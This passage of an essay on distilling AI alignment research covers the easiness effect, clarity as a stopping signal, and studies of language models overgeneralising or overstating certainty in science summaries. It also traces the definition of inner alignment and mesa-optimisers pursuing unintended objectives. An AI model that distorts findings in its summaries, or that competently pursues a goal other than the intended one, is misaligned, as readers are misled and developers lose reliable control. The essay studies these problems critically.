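Tabloid and specialist articles differ in more than vocabulary, so Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) controlled for the other differences in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* by writing their own texts. They chose 43 students who strongly believed that people are causing climate change and weren't studying a related science. Each student read four short texts. Two attributed climate change to human activity, such as releasing methane, and two to natural causes, such as changes in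 the sun's activity. The claim was always easy to understand, but the explanation supporting it was either in everyday words or full of technical terms and abbreviations. The students answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
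| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to leave the judgement to an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

(Scharrer and colleagues describe the last row the wrong way round in one part of their paper, but their table and their discussion agree that an easy text about a human cause made students less inclined to rely on an expert.)

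They conclude that easiness matters only when readers already believe the claim, and the last three rows support this. The figures for agreement are less clear, because the students' starting points differed slightly. For the human causes, agreement stayed about the same after an easy text and fell by half a point after a difficult one. For the natural causes, it rose by half a point after an easy text and hardly moved after a difficult one. In both cases, the easy text left readers about half a point more favourable than the difficult one did. So a reader who starts out sceptical of an argument about AI risk may still be swayed by a clear version of it.

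The same figures also suggest a less worrying account of the human causes. The difficult texts made the students less confident in something they had good reason to believe, and the easy texts left them no more convinced than before.

Other researchers have found the easiness effect in several subjects, including technology, psychology and education. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) found it in animated videos. In the study, 179 university students, none of them studying psychology, watched four short videos summarising psychological research. The narrator read either the original abstract or a summary for the general public. Students who heard the plain summaries found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and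 how to resist it, but this made no difference.

According to their review of earlier work, other precautions work a little better. Readers are more cautious if they learn that a claim is controversial, that the subject is complicated, or that fact-checkers dispute the text. But easy texts keep at least some of their advantage in these cases, and also when the source is untrustworthy. In some studies, however, readers found a text more credible if it had references and details of methods, even though these made it harder to read.

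Someone who has understood an explanation is in a better position to judge it than someone who hasn't, and should feel more confident, so greater confidence isn't necessarily overconfidence. These experiments measured belief and confidence, not whether readers became worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones. Salzmann and colleagues acknowledge that extra trust may do good if the research is valid and the summary is accurate.

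Scharrer and colleagues have a deeper disagreement with the advocates of distillation. They also write about the "competent outsider", but they mean someone who knows which experts to trust and leaves the judgement to them. They would think a reader who feels able to judge the claim directly is making a mistake, while distillation is supposed to make judging it directly possible. Deferring is good advice for a question about blood pressure, where the relevant experts mostly agree and have evidence that the reader hasn't seen. It is less useful for conceptual alignment work, because most of the evidence is in the argument itself, and the experts disagree about which work is any good, so an outsider who defers still has to choose between them.

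### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more general reason to be wary of ideas that feel clear. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a rough way of deciding when they have thought about something enough.
2. They use the feeling of clarity, which normally comes with understanding. When a matter feels clear, they stop.
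3. Understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. A system of ideas can provide this ease without being true.
4. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can design a system to provide as much of it as possible, and so has an advantage over someone who has to fit the facts.
5. People will therefore tend to stop examining such a system before they find its flaws.

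Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical measures that bureaucracies use. A conspiracy theory gives its believers a ready explanation for almost anything in the news. A single score lets an administrator compare any two schools quickly and makes it easy to forget what it leaves out.

The easiness effect partly supports the second premise, since people who have read an easy text often feel less need for an expert. But the evidence that they stop looking for more information is mixed. Salzmann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which readers of plain summaries were more interested in seeing the full article than readers of scientific abstracts. In their own experiment, the two groups were about equally interested in reading the paper or watching another video on the subject. Easy summaries therefore seem able to increase people's confidence without reducing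 their interest in learning more.

The best objection to Nguyen is that clarity also exposes mistakes. A precise claim gives critics something to refute, and one good refutation can help everyone who reads it, including people who would otherwise have stopped thinking too early. One critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument was so clear that the raters quickly agreed it was worthless, although a language model praised it. An obscure argument can survive for years because nobody is sure what it means. Readers also stop thinking about obscure texts, usually because they give up.

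Nguyen can reply that he means the feeling of clarity. A conspiracy theory feels clear to its believers, but it isn't precise, and they can adjust it to fit whatever happens. This is a good reply, but it weakens his argument as a case against clear writing. A text is most dangerous when it gives readers a sense of mastery but nothing definite to check. For example, the slogan that reward is not the optimisation target is easy to apply to new cases, but it is less definite than Turner's two probabilities.

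Nguyen mainly worries about people who manipulate others on purpose, and most distillers are honest. But a distiller who leaves out an awkward step because it spoils the explanation gets some of the manipulator's advantage without intending to.

### Ideas that look obvious afterwards

Clarity can also lead readers to undervalue a good idea. In March 2008 ten theoretical computer scientists, including Scott Aaronson, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, complained that the committees choosing papers for their field's conferences gave too little weight to conceptual contributions and treated technical simplicity as a fault.

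*On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues, 2008) uses "conceptual contributions" to mean those that people can explain briefly, with little notation, and that still change how others see a subject. This differs from Carlsmith's idea, which depends on how people can check the work. A paper with a complete proof can make a conceptual contribution in Aaronson and colleagues' sense, for instance by asking a question that nobody had thought to ask.

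The statement argues that experts who absorb such an idea soon find it obvious, because it has become part of how they think. When they evaluate the paper, they forget that they didn't think this way before. The statement recommends asking anyone who complains that an idea is obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

The same thing could easily happen to deconfusion. Today's students aren't impressed that they can avoid the old confusions about infinity, because they never had them. If alignment researchers succeed in replacing a confused way of thinking, later readers may not see why the work was needed.

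Lee (2008), in *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*, reports that the programme committee for that year's STOC, one of the field's two leading general conferences, had already agreed before meeting to be more open to conceptual papers that it might otherwise overlook for lack of technical depth. The committee invited papers that "broaden the reach of theory" or raise important problems, and tried to count a simple proof in a paper's favour. It accepted 80 of 325 submissions (about 25%). The other leading conference, FOCS, repeated this invitation for its next meeting. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the policy let in more conceptual papers, or whether those papers turned out to be important.

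Many of the 102 comments on Aaronson's *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory* (2008) were supportive, and a few described cases. After some of his papers were narrowly rejected, Daniel Golovin improved the results and simplified the proofs. He resubmitted the papers to conferences that were no more prestigious, and got much less favourable reviews. Maleq Khan wrote that reviewers kept objecting that his group's method was very simple, and that only one reviewer, over several submissions, had considered this an advantage. Neither could rule out that the later reviewers were just harsher. Still, Golovin's case is about as close as the discussion came to a test, because he changed the clarity of the work and strengthened the results at the same time.

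The mathematician Henry Cohn doubted that experts usually find important ideas obvious afterwards. Cryptographers had produced several simple and deep ideas in the 1980s, and they knew these weren't obvious because they had to explain them carefully to every new student. Cohn suggested that when experts call an idea obvious, they often mean that it was already circulating and nobody had bothered to write it down. But he agreed that researchers were too impressed by technical difficulty.

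Aaronson answered with a famous case from the same period, the paper by Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldreich recalled that committees had rejected it three times for no good reason, although the basic concepts were there from the first version. Paul Beame, who had seen drafts as a graduate student, remembered the rejected versions as missing an important part. Cohn guessed that the referees had noticed the new concepts and wrongly thought that they wouldn't lead anywhere. That would be a serious error, but not the one the statement described. Nobody produced the referees' reports, so this case doesn't settle the debate, although it is the best example anyone offered.

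Salil Vadhan, who had signed the statement, conceded that he and the others had no statistics and were relying on their impressions. He wasn't sure what would count as convincing evidence, since people disagree about what is conceptual and how much it should matter.

James Lee raised a different objection, that technical difficulty can help show whether an idea is really new. Researchers often propose a new version of an old problem, but if the old method solves it with hardly any changes, they may not have learned anything. In the comments on his post, he invented a paper about a satellite that has to photograph many places and wait at each one for an uncertain time. The abstract describes a fast algorithm whose answer is always within 50% of the best possible. The whole solution is to add the average waiting times to the travelling times and run a well-known algorithm. An evaluator who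 had resolved never to say "that's obvious" would have trouble rejecting the paper.

Another commenter there thought that committees could at least see whether a technical paper solved an open problem, but judged conceptual papers largely by their authors' names. That would be another way for the guru effect to return, since reviewers who can't rely on difficulty and find importance hard to judge may fall back on reputation.

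There is independent evidence that people misremember what they used to find obvious. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who learned how it ended gave that outcome a higher probability than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The study was about a war rather than a theorem, but its result is a problem for the statement's advice that evaluators recall what they thought before reading an article, because hindsight distorts that kind of memory.

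### Precautions for readers of alignment work

Impressive equations and easy prose mainly affect how people judge work outside their own field. In alignment, this includes many highly qualified people. A machine learning engineer would probably notice a meaningless equation, but may be no better than anyone else at judging an analogy between training and evolution. A philosopher may have the opposite problem. Established alignment researchers seem more likely to dismiss a clear idea as trivial, though the only evidence is a handful of stories from computer science.

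Readers can guard against hindsight bias by writing down their views before they read. Before reading the argument from evolution and birth control, for example, they could note how likely they think a trained AI system is to acquire unintended goals, and the best reason they know on each side. If their notes already include the comparison with evolution, they can fairly call it obvious. They can also see how much the text changed their estimate and look for the sentence that changed it. The notes won't show whether the change was justified, but readers can question it more easily once they have noticed it.

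This doesn't work as well for a new concept, because nobody can record an opinion of shards before hearing of them. A reader could instead write down how they would tackle a problem the concept is supposed to help with, such as predicting what a system will do after training on certain rewards, and try again after reading about it. If the second answer is no better, the explanation hasn't helped them much, however clear it felt.

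Telling readers to be careful is probably not enough, since the video about the easiness effect did nothing. A distiller might do better to give them a task, such as finding the weakest premise or writing one question for a specialist. No experiment has tried this with alignment texts either, but it would at least make readers take longer to decide that they have thought enough.

Equations in alignment papers are rarely nonsense. More often they are correct but support less than the surrounding prose suggests, as when Wentworth cited his Telephone Theorem for a claim about low-dimensional summaries that it didn't prove. Eriksson's experiment gives no reason to think that technical training protects readers from being misled in this way. An easy test would be to add a true but irrelevant theorem to one of two alignment posts and ask researchers to rate both. Meanwhile, readers can ask which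 sentence of the argument would fail if the theorem were false. If they can't find one, they should give the theorem no weight. If they can't follow the argument well enough to look, they can suspend judgement, as Project LANA did with the abc proof, rather than treat their confusion as evidence of depth or error.

Reviewers could take a similar precaution with little effort. Before sending them a paper, an editor could describe only the problem it addresses and ask for a few sentences on how they would expect to solve it. A reviewer who describes the paper's main idea in advance has good grounds for calling it obvious. If a reviewer suggests something else or has no idea, and later complains that the paper is too simple, the editor can show them their earlier answer.

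## What is lost or altered when an idea is summarised?

Psychologists who study clarity usually keep the content of a text the same and vary how easy it is to read. Anyone who summarises an idea also changes the content, because they have to leave things out, and they may report a different claim without noticing.

Summaries often drop qualifications. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. A report mentioned chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and a small language model paraphrased it as the explanation.

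A summary can also widen the scope of a claim. One clinical trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote a language model's summary that called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and the conclusion they quote from the original didn't mention safety.

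Readers may also mistake a vivid example for the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its ideas by comparing training to evolution. In a footnote, the writers warned that they didn't expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny", and they presented more careful arguments later. Someone who has heard only that evolution selected humans to reproduce, yet humans use birth control, may think that refuting the analogy refutes the paper.

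Finally, a conjecture can turn into an established result. This may take several summaries, none of them badly wrong.

### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

Scientists summarise one another's work whenever they cite it, often in a single sentence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one belief through these citations. Many researchers believed that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers that addressed the belief and the 675 citations connecting them.

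He found that authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the belief. Many papers repeated it without presenting any data on it, so it seemed to have much more support than it did. Some authors cited a hypothesis as fact. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, the most authoritative papers included four from the same laboratory, two of which used the same data without citing each other. The blog's own summary wrongly said the belief was about Alzheimer's patients.

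Greenberg studied only one belief, and his results don't show that it was false. But other researchers have used his method and found something similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors repeatedly cited papers that shared their view, while a paper questioning whether the operation worked was cited only twice.

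### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for a more specific change in 4,900 summaries from ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the treatment was effective" is about the patients in a trial, whereas "the treatment is effective" seems to be about everyone. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were about twice as high for a summary of an abstract as for the abstract itself.

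Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the full articles, written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of containing such conclusions were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

Overall, telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained one, compared with only 20 of the abstracts themselves.

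| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learn to make broad, confident statements because the people who rate their answers during training prefer them. They can only guess why the instruction backfired, but they compare it to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

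These figures count changes in wording, and some of the changes hardly matter. In one published example, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison with people who hadn't had surgery. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study shows models relaxing the careful language of abstracts, not exaggerating the evidence. This objection is fair for the surgery example, but the dulaglutide summary left out information that a doctor would need.

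Wilkins's report on the study in Futurism left out some of its qualifications, saying that as many as 73% of seemingly reliable answers from chatbots could be inaccurate. That figure was for one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, summarising medical abstracts after one particular instruction, and it counted broadened conclusions rather than inaccurate answers in general.

### Have newer models improved?

Belem and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, but measured certainty instead of scope. They gave each model 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and asked it to rewrite them as if for The New York Times. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

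| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 was more likely to make a finding sound less certain, which also misreports it. Larger Claude models did better than smaller ones (Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75% of the sentences), but larger GPT models did not do better than smaller ones. Journalists reporting the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, but this comparison is rough because they had other information and weren't trying to rewrite a single sentence.

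The measure is also rough. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average opinion of a group of human judges better than a typical judge did, but the judges agreed only weakly with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many readers may not notice some of the changes that were counted.

Repeated paraphrasing can make claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of them. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, 40% were more certain than the originals. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

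More specific instructions helped a little. Belem and colleagues told five models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. Across those models, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The models had been raising certainty much more often than they lowered it, and the instructions evened this out, but most of the errors remained. Making a model's choice of words less random is no more reliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it reduced generalised conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty.

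The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether distortion has become less common since 2025. Distortion remained common in large models in the first half of 2026, and neither study covers models released since then.

Outsiders may take a claim to be broader than its author intended, even if nobody changes a word. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to 432 people. Compared with most scientists, laypeople thought these conclusions applied more widely and were more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. An expert who writes a distillation may therefore choose a sentence that newcomers would misread, even though colleagues would read it correctly.

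### What happened to "inner alignment"

Readers can usually check a summary of a medical finding against the finding's numbers. A conceptual term often has only its definition to check against, and the definition can easily change, as it has for "inner alignment".

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. Developers train a system to do well by some standard, called the base objective. Training may produce a system that itself searches, considering possible actions and picking those that score well on an internal objective. This system is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem was "eliminating the base-mesa objective gap". Outer alignment was the separate problem of making the base objective match what the developers want.

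Developers might train a system in mazes where every door is red, rewarding it for reaching the door. The system might learn to look for red things instead. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues described the danger that a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't.

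When Hubinger explained the paper on AXRP, he kept the original condition that the model "is itself doing optimization". Other people dropped it and took the description of the danger as the definition, using "inner alignment" for any failure that occurs "when your capabilities generalize but your objective does not". The term then referred to how a system behaves rather than what happens inside it. Hubinger quoted this broader meaning in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, where he tried to restore the narrower one.

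One entry in the Berkeley distillation contest found a third meaning, which it attributed to Wentworth. He counted a failure as one of inner alignment only if training had stopped short of the best possible result on the training data. The three meanings give different answers about systems that all head for the red object:

| System | Hubinger's meaning | Broader meaning | Wentworth's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
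| Searches for ways to reach red things, after training only with red doors | Failure | Failure | Not a failure |
| Follows fixed habits that lead it to red things, after the same training | Not a failure | Failure | Not a failure |
| Searches for red things, because developers stopped training before it had learned about the blue doors in its training mazes | Failure | Unclear | Failure |

Differences in what people meant by "inner misalignment" caused confusion. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes how its writer, then new to the field, would hear about a case of inner misalignment and wonder how anyone knew that a mesa-optimiser was present. The writer discovered much later that the other person had meant something else.

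Hubinger's clarification gave the broader idea its own name, objective robustness. Some researchers adopted it, including a team whose game-playing agent had learned to go to the end of a level instead of to the coin. They used the new name so that nobody would think they had found a mesa-optimiser. But Hubinger also changed his own definition slightly. A system's own objective no longer had to match the base objective, as long as a system pursuing its own objective perfectly would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.

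Readers still found the terms hard to pin down. One asked what it meant for an objective to be aligned with humans. Hubinger edited a definition in response, and the reader pointed out that he had now defined two terms by each other. Another reader wanted at least a toy mathematical model. Hubinger thought humans probably counted as mesa-optimisers but weren't a central example, so birth control, the best-known illustration of inner misalignment, is an awkward one to learn from. *Refactoring alignment attempt 2* tried to combine the competing pictures. A commenter replied that a good way of dividing up alignment would give each problem to only a few parts of the system, which none of these pictures did.

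Explanation seems to have caused the main change of meaning. The 2019 paper explicitly defines an optimiser by its internal search, so people who left this out were describing a different idea. But the memorable phrase they used instead also came from the paper. They had a practical reason to prefer it, because anyone can see a system go to a red object, while it is much harder to tell whether the system is searching. Later attempts to restate the definitions revealed problems in the originals. For example, the paper relied on the objective that an observer could infer from a system's behaviour, but nobody could say exactly how a perfect observer would tell a strange goal from a mistake.

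### What cheap explanations cost

Language models can now produce a first explanation of a difficult text in minutes, which helps readers who would otherwise have none. Some evidence suggests that they write well enough. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) describes a small trial in which 20 experts generally found scientific texts more understandable and more exciting after a model had improved them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) mentions earlier studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and the models invented fewer facts. It questions whether this settles the matter, partly because some of the evidence comes from AI judges, which may favour AI writing.

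*Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries varied enormously in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts they summarised. Good prose has also become a less reliable sign of good research. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports on a study by Mathijs De Vaan, who found that poor writing tended to go with poor research when people wrote their own papers. Among papers written with language models, polished and complex writing often accompanied work that journals didn't accept.

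In the earlier made-up example, a hasty text took each reader 6 hours, and a careful version took 2. Suppose a model produces the careful version without using any human time, and one person spends 8 hours reading both to check that they match. Each later reader saves 4 hours, so the time saved equals the time spent after two readers, compared with fourteen when a human distiller wrote the careful version.

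But this works only if people read the same explanation. If each person asks a model for their own, they all have to either spend 6 hours on the original or trust the model. The explanations may also differ in ways that suit the person asking. *Narrative License*, from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs. A sceptic and an enthusiast could each ask about shard theory and come away more confident in what they already thought.

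Machine-written explanation removes some research debt but creates what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt, and volunteers may not do the checking needed to clear it. Oderinwale (2025) notes in *Distilling Research at Scale* that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on research, have no comments.

Models could do part of the checking. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that changes how certain a claim is. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist that would help, with questions such as whether a summary has turned a speculative idea into an established fact. Such checks should catch a missing "may". They seem less likely to catch the change in "inner alignment", because the broader definition was no more certain than the original and used a phrase much like one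 in the paper.

### Checking a summary against its source

The most obvious safeguard is to ask the author to approve the summary. This helped with the reviews of natural abstractions and shard theory, but authors can be too generous to their own work and may approve an overstatement that was already in the original. The Pennsylvania researchers examined 194,631 social science articles whose designs could show only association. On average, 46% used causal language in the title or abstract. Authors can also forget what they wrote. One of Hubinger's co-authors commented that the 2019 paper had only implied the definition of a mesa-optimiser, although the paper's introduction states the definition.

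A distiller can also link each statement to the exact passage that supports it. *Micropublications* proposes a format for citing individual claims instead of whole papers, partly in response to Greenberg's findings, so that readers can trace the support for each claim. This is needed outside medicine too. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* followed citations through 764 documents about food and 2,926 about water, looking for chains that ended in a document that gave no source or didn't contain the claim.

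Exact links make a false citation easy to spot, but only for readers who follow them. They are also less useful when a passage depends on definitions elsewhere. For example, a distiller who used the broad meaning of "inner alignment" could link to the sentence in the 2019 paper about abilities carrying over when the objective does not. A reader who checked only that sentence would think the distiller had reported the paper's definition correctly.

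A distiller should include a few sentences on how the summary differs from the original, so that a critic can tell whether an objection applies to the original or only to the summary. For example, someone explaining inner alignment could write that they use the term for any system that competently pursues the wrong goal, whereas the 2019 paper applied it only to systems that search. They could also say which examples are their own and which conditions they have left out.

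The Berkeley entry included a more general note that its accounts of other researchers' views were interpretations and might contain mistakes. This was honest, but readers couldn't tell from it where the mistakes might be. A list of specific changes shows them where to look, though it can include only the changes the distiller noticed. To find others, a second person could read the summary first, write down the claims they expect to find in the original, and then compare their notes with it.

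## Does rewarding legible work draw research towards what is easy to communicate?

A bad summary distorts an existing idea. Rewarding ideas for being easy to explain may also affect which ideas people develop, even if every explanation is accurate.

The political scientist James C. Scott describes the general problem in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted to know how much timber they had, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The new forests were legible, meaning officials could easily count and compare them, and at first they yielded plenty of wood. Later plantings did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and other life that kept the soil healthy. The timber counts may have been accurate, but changing the forest to make counting easier damaged it.

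A similar argument about research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Funders, employers and editors reward work that they can assess.
2. Researchers do more of what gets rewarded.
3. How easily people can assess work on a question is only loosely related to how important the question is.
4. So researchers neglect some important questions.

This conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Suppose researchers start by dividing their time equally between easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge questions, and rewards then lead them to spend 80% of it on the easy-to-judge ones. The table shows two made-up cases.

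| | Easy questions that are important | Hard questions that are important | Time on important questions before | Time on important questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions tend to matter more | 70% | 10% | 40% | 58% |
| Hard questions tend to matter more | 30% | 50% | 40% | 34% |

In both cases, researchers spend less time on important questions that are hard to judge. But in the first case they spend more time on important questions overall, so a funder might reasonably accept the loss. To show that rewarding legible work does harm on balance, a critic needs evidence about whether important questions tend to be harder to judge, or a reason to think that the neglected questions matter far more than the others.

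### What employers and training programmes reward

*Call For Distillers* led to contests and courses, but most alignment researchers get their rewards from employers and training programmes. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), the training programme MATS drew on 31 interviews to sort researchers into Connectors, who start new lines of research, Iterators, who run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Both the large AI companies and the smallest safety organisations mainly wanted Iterators. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, although MATS thought the field might gain more from people who set research agendas.

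Employers may prefer experimenters because experiments are easy to judge, but the interviews suggest simpler reasons. The large companies had a backlog of experiments, and many organisations didn't have enough senior staff to supervise newcomers. One person with a new agenda can also keep several Iterators busy. The preference may not last, because most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over routine experiments.

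The interviews also contain some evidence against the first premise. Employers cared most about whether they or a colleague they trusted had worked with a candidate, and learned more from this than from publications. A colleague can see that someone thinks well even if that person has published little, so employers can reward work that outsiders can't assess, as long as an insider has watched it being done.

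Admissions data show little sign of a filter against theory. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers 2,203 applications to its summer 2026 programme.

| Track | Applied | Reached review by mentors | Ranked by at least one mentor's group | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 (6.4%) |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 (5.2%) |

Of the applicants who reached the mentors, 33% of those interested in theory were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 23% of those interested in empirical work. But applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS made only 126 offers. At least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants must therefore have chosen the empirical track too, and some may have got in for their experimental skills. Theory also includes mathematics, which is often easier to check than a conceptual argument. And these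 figures don't show how many applicants had already switched to experiments before they applied.

One part of the process did favour familiar work. In the empirical track, MATS multiplied each applicant's score for research skills by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely their experience matched the projects they were applying for. Research skills made up half of the total, so someone with a perfect research score but the weakest match lost 20 points out of 100. This makes sense for a programme that has to match people with mentors, but it would be a poor way to find someone with an unfamiliar agenda.

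There is less evidence about funders, and what Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI provide is mixed. It made the first grant despite its advisers' doubts, and a larger one after an expert praised a mathematical paper. Two grants are also too few to show a pattern. A proper test would need funders to record how easy each application was to assess and compare the ones they accepted with the ones they rejected.

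### How researchers respond

In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations strongly advised job hunters to publish their work, because they wanted proof that applicants could do the job. This is sensible advice, but it gives job hunters a reason to choose projects that will soon produce something to show.

One MATS mentor described a conflict of incentives in which trainees' careers benefit most from legible projects, even if mentors want them to think carefully. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing only a few blog posts, and believed that this time had led to deeper thinking later. An applicant without a technical background reported trouble finding any mentor who would leave time for just thinking about intelligence, and said most seemed to want somebody to test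 a specific hypothesis.

Established researchers feel the pressure too. In late 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, described splitting his research time about equally between philosophy and essays on how AI progress depends on computing power. Progress was easier to show with the essays, and more people wanted them. He suspected that the philosophy was generally more important, and that demand wasn't a very good guide to importance. He also needed to produce some legible research for his job.

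Another philosopher considered working on questions such as how AI systems should weigh different people's preferences, but chose other alignment research instead. The reasons included AI researchers' lack of interest in philosophy and the difficulty of getting anyone to read a book-length answer. But the philosopher also doubted that the questions could be settled, noting that Derek Parfit had spent decades on a major work of ethics that convinced few of his colleagues. Avoiding a question because you don't expect to answer it may be a good decision, regardless of which work is rewarded.

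These accounts are good evidence that some people feel drawn towards legible work, but they don't show how much other research this work displaces. Ord still spent half his time on philosophy, and people who never noticed the pressure had no reason to write about it. His suspicion is the most direct evidence here that the work most in demand may not be the most important, but it is one person's opinion of his own work.

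### When solving a problem brings danger closer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, makes a different argument about legibility in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while the problem seems unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow a release without solving them.

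Dai infers that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it removes a reason to wait. Suppose leaders will release a powerful system as soon as they can see no unsolved problem. They know of one problem that will take four years to solve, but haven't recognised another that will take six. They will release the system two years too early. If more researchers help solve the known problem in three years, the release will be three years too early. But if somebody gets the leaders to recognise the other problem, they will wait the full six years. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it".

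He worked this out while trying to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He realised he really wanted them to work on illegible problems, and above all to make those problems legible.

Dai is writing about the legibility of a problem to the people who decide whether to release an AI system. The selection argument is about the legibility of a piece of work to the people who review it. The two can differ:

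| | Reviewers can assess the work | Reviewers struggle to assess the work |
|---|---|---|
| Easily understood problem | Testing whether a model will help someone make a bioweapon | Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture |
| Obscure problem | Demski's theorems about when an agent would rewrite itself | Attempts to explain what makes philosophical reasoning good |

Dai's argument supports distillation that explains why a neglected problem matters. It doesn't support distilling solutions to problems that leaders already understand, and would count against doing so if that hastened a release. It is also a reason not to use legibility to decide what to fund. Dai thinks problems that are illegible to leaders are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders too. If so, a funder who supports only what is already clear would turn away many of the people best placed to explain the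 other problems.

The journal's requirement that a submission make a precise claim is a milder filter. Demski's paper might meet it, even though few policymakers have heard of his problem, but a paper by a philosopher still trying to work out what the problem is probably wouldn't.

### Will leaders wait?

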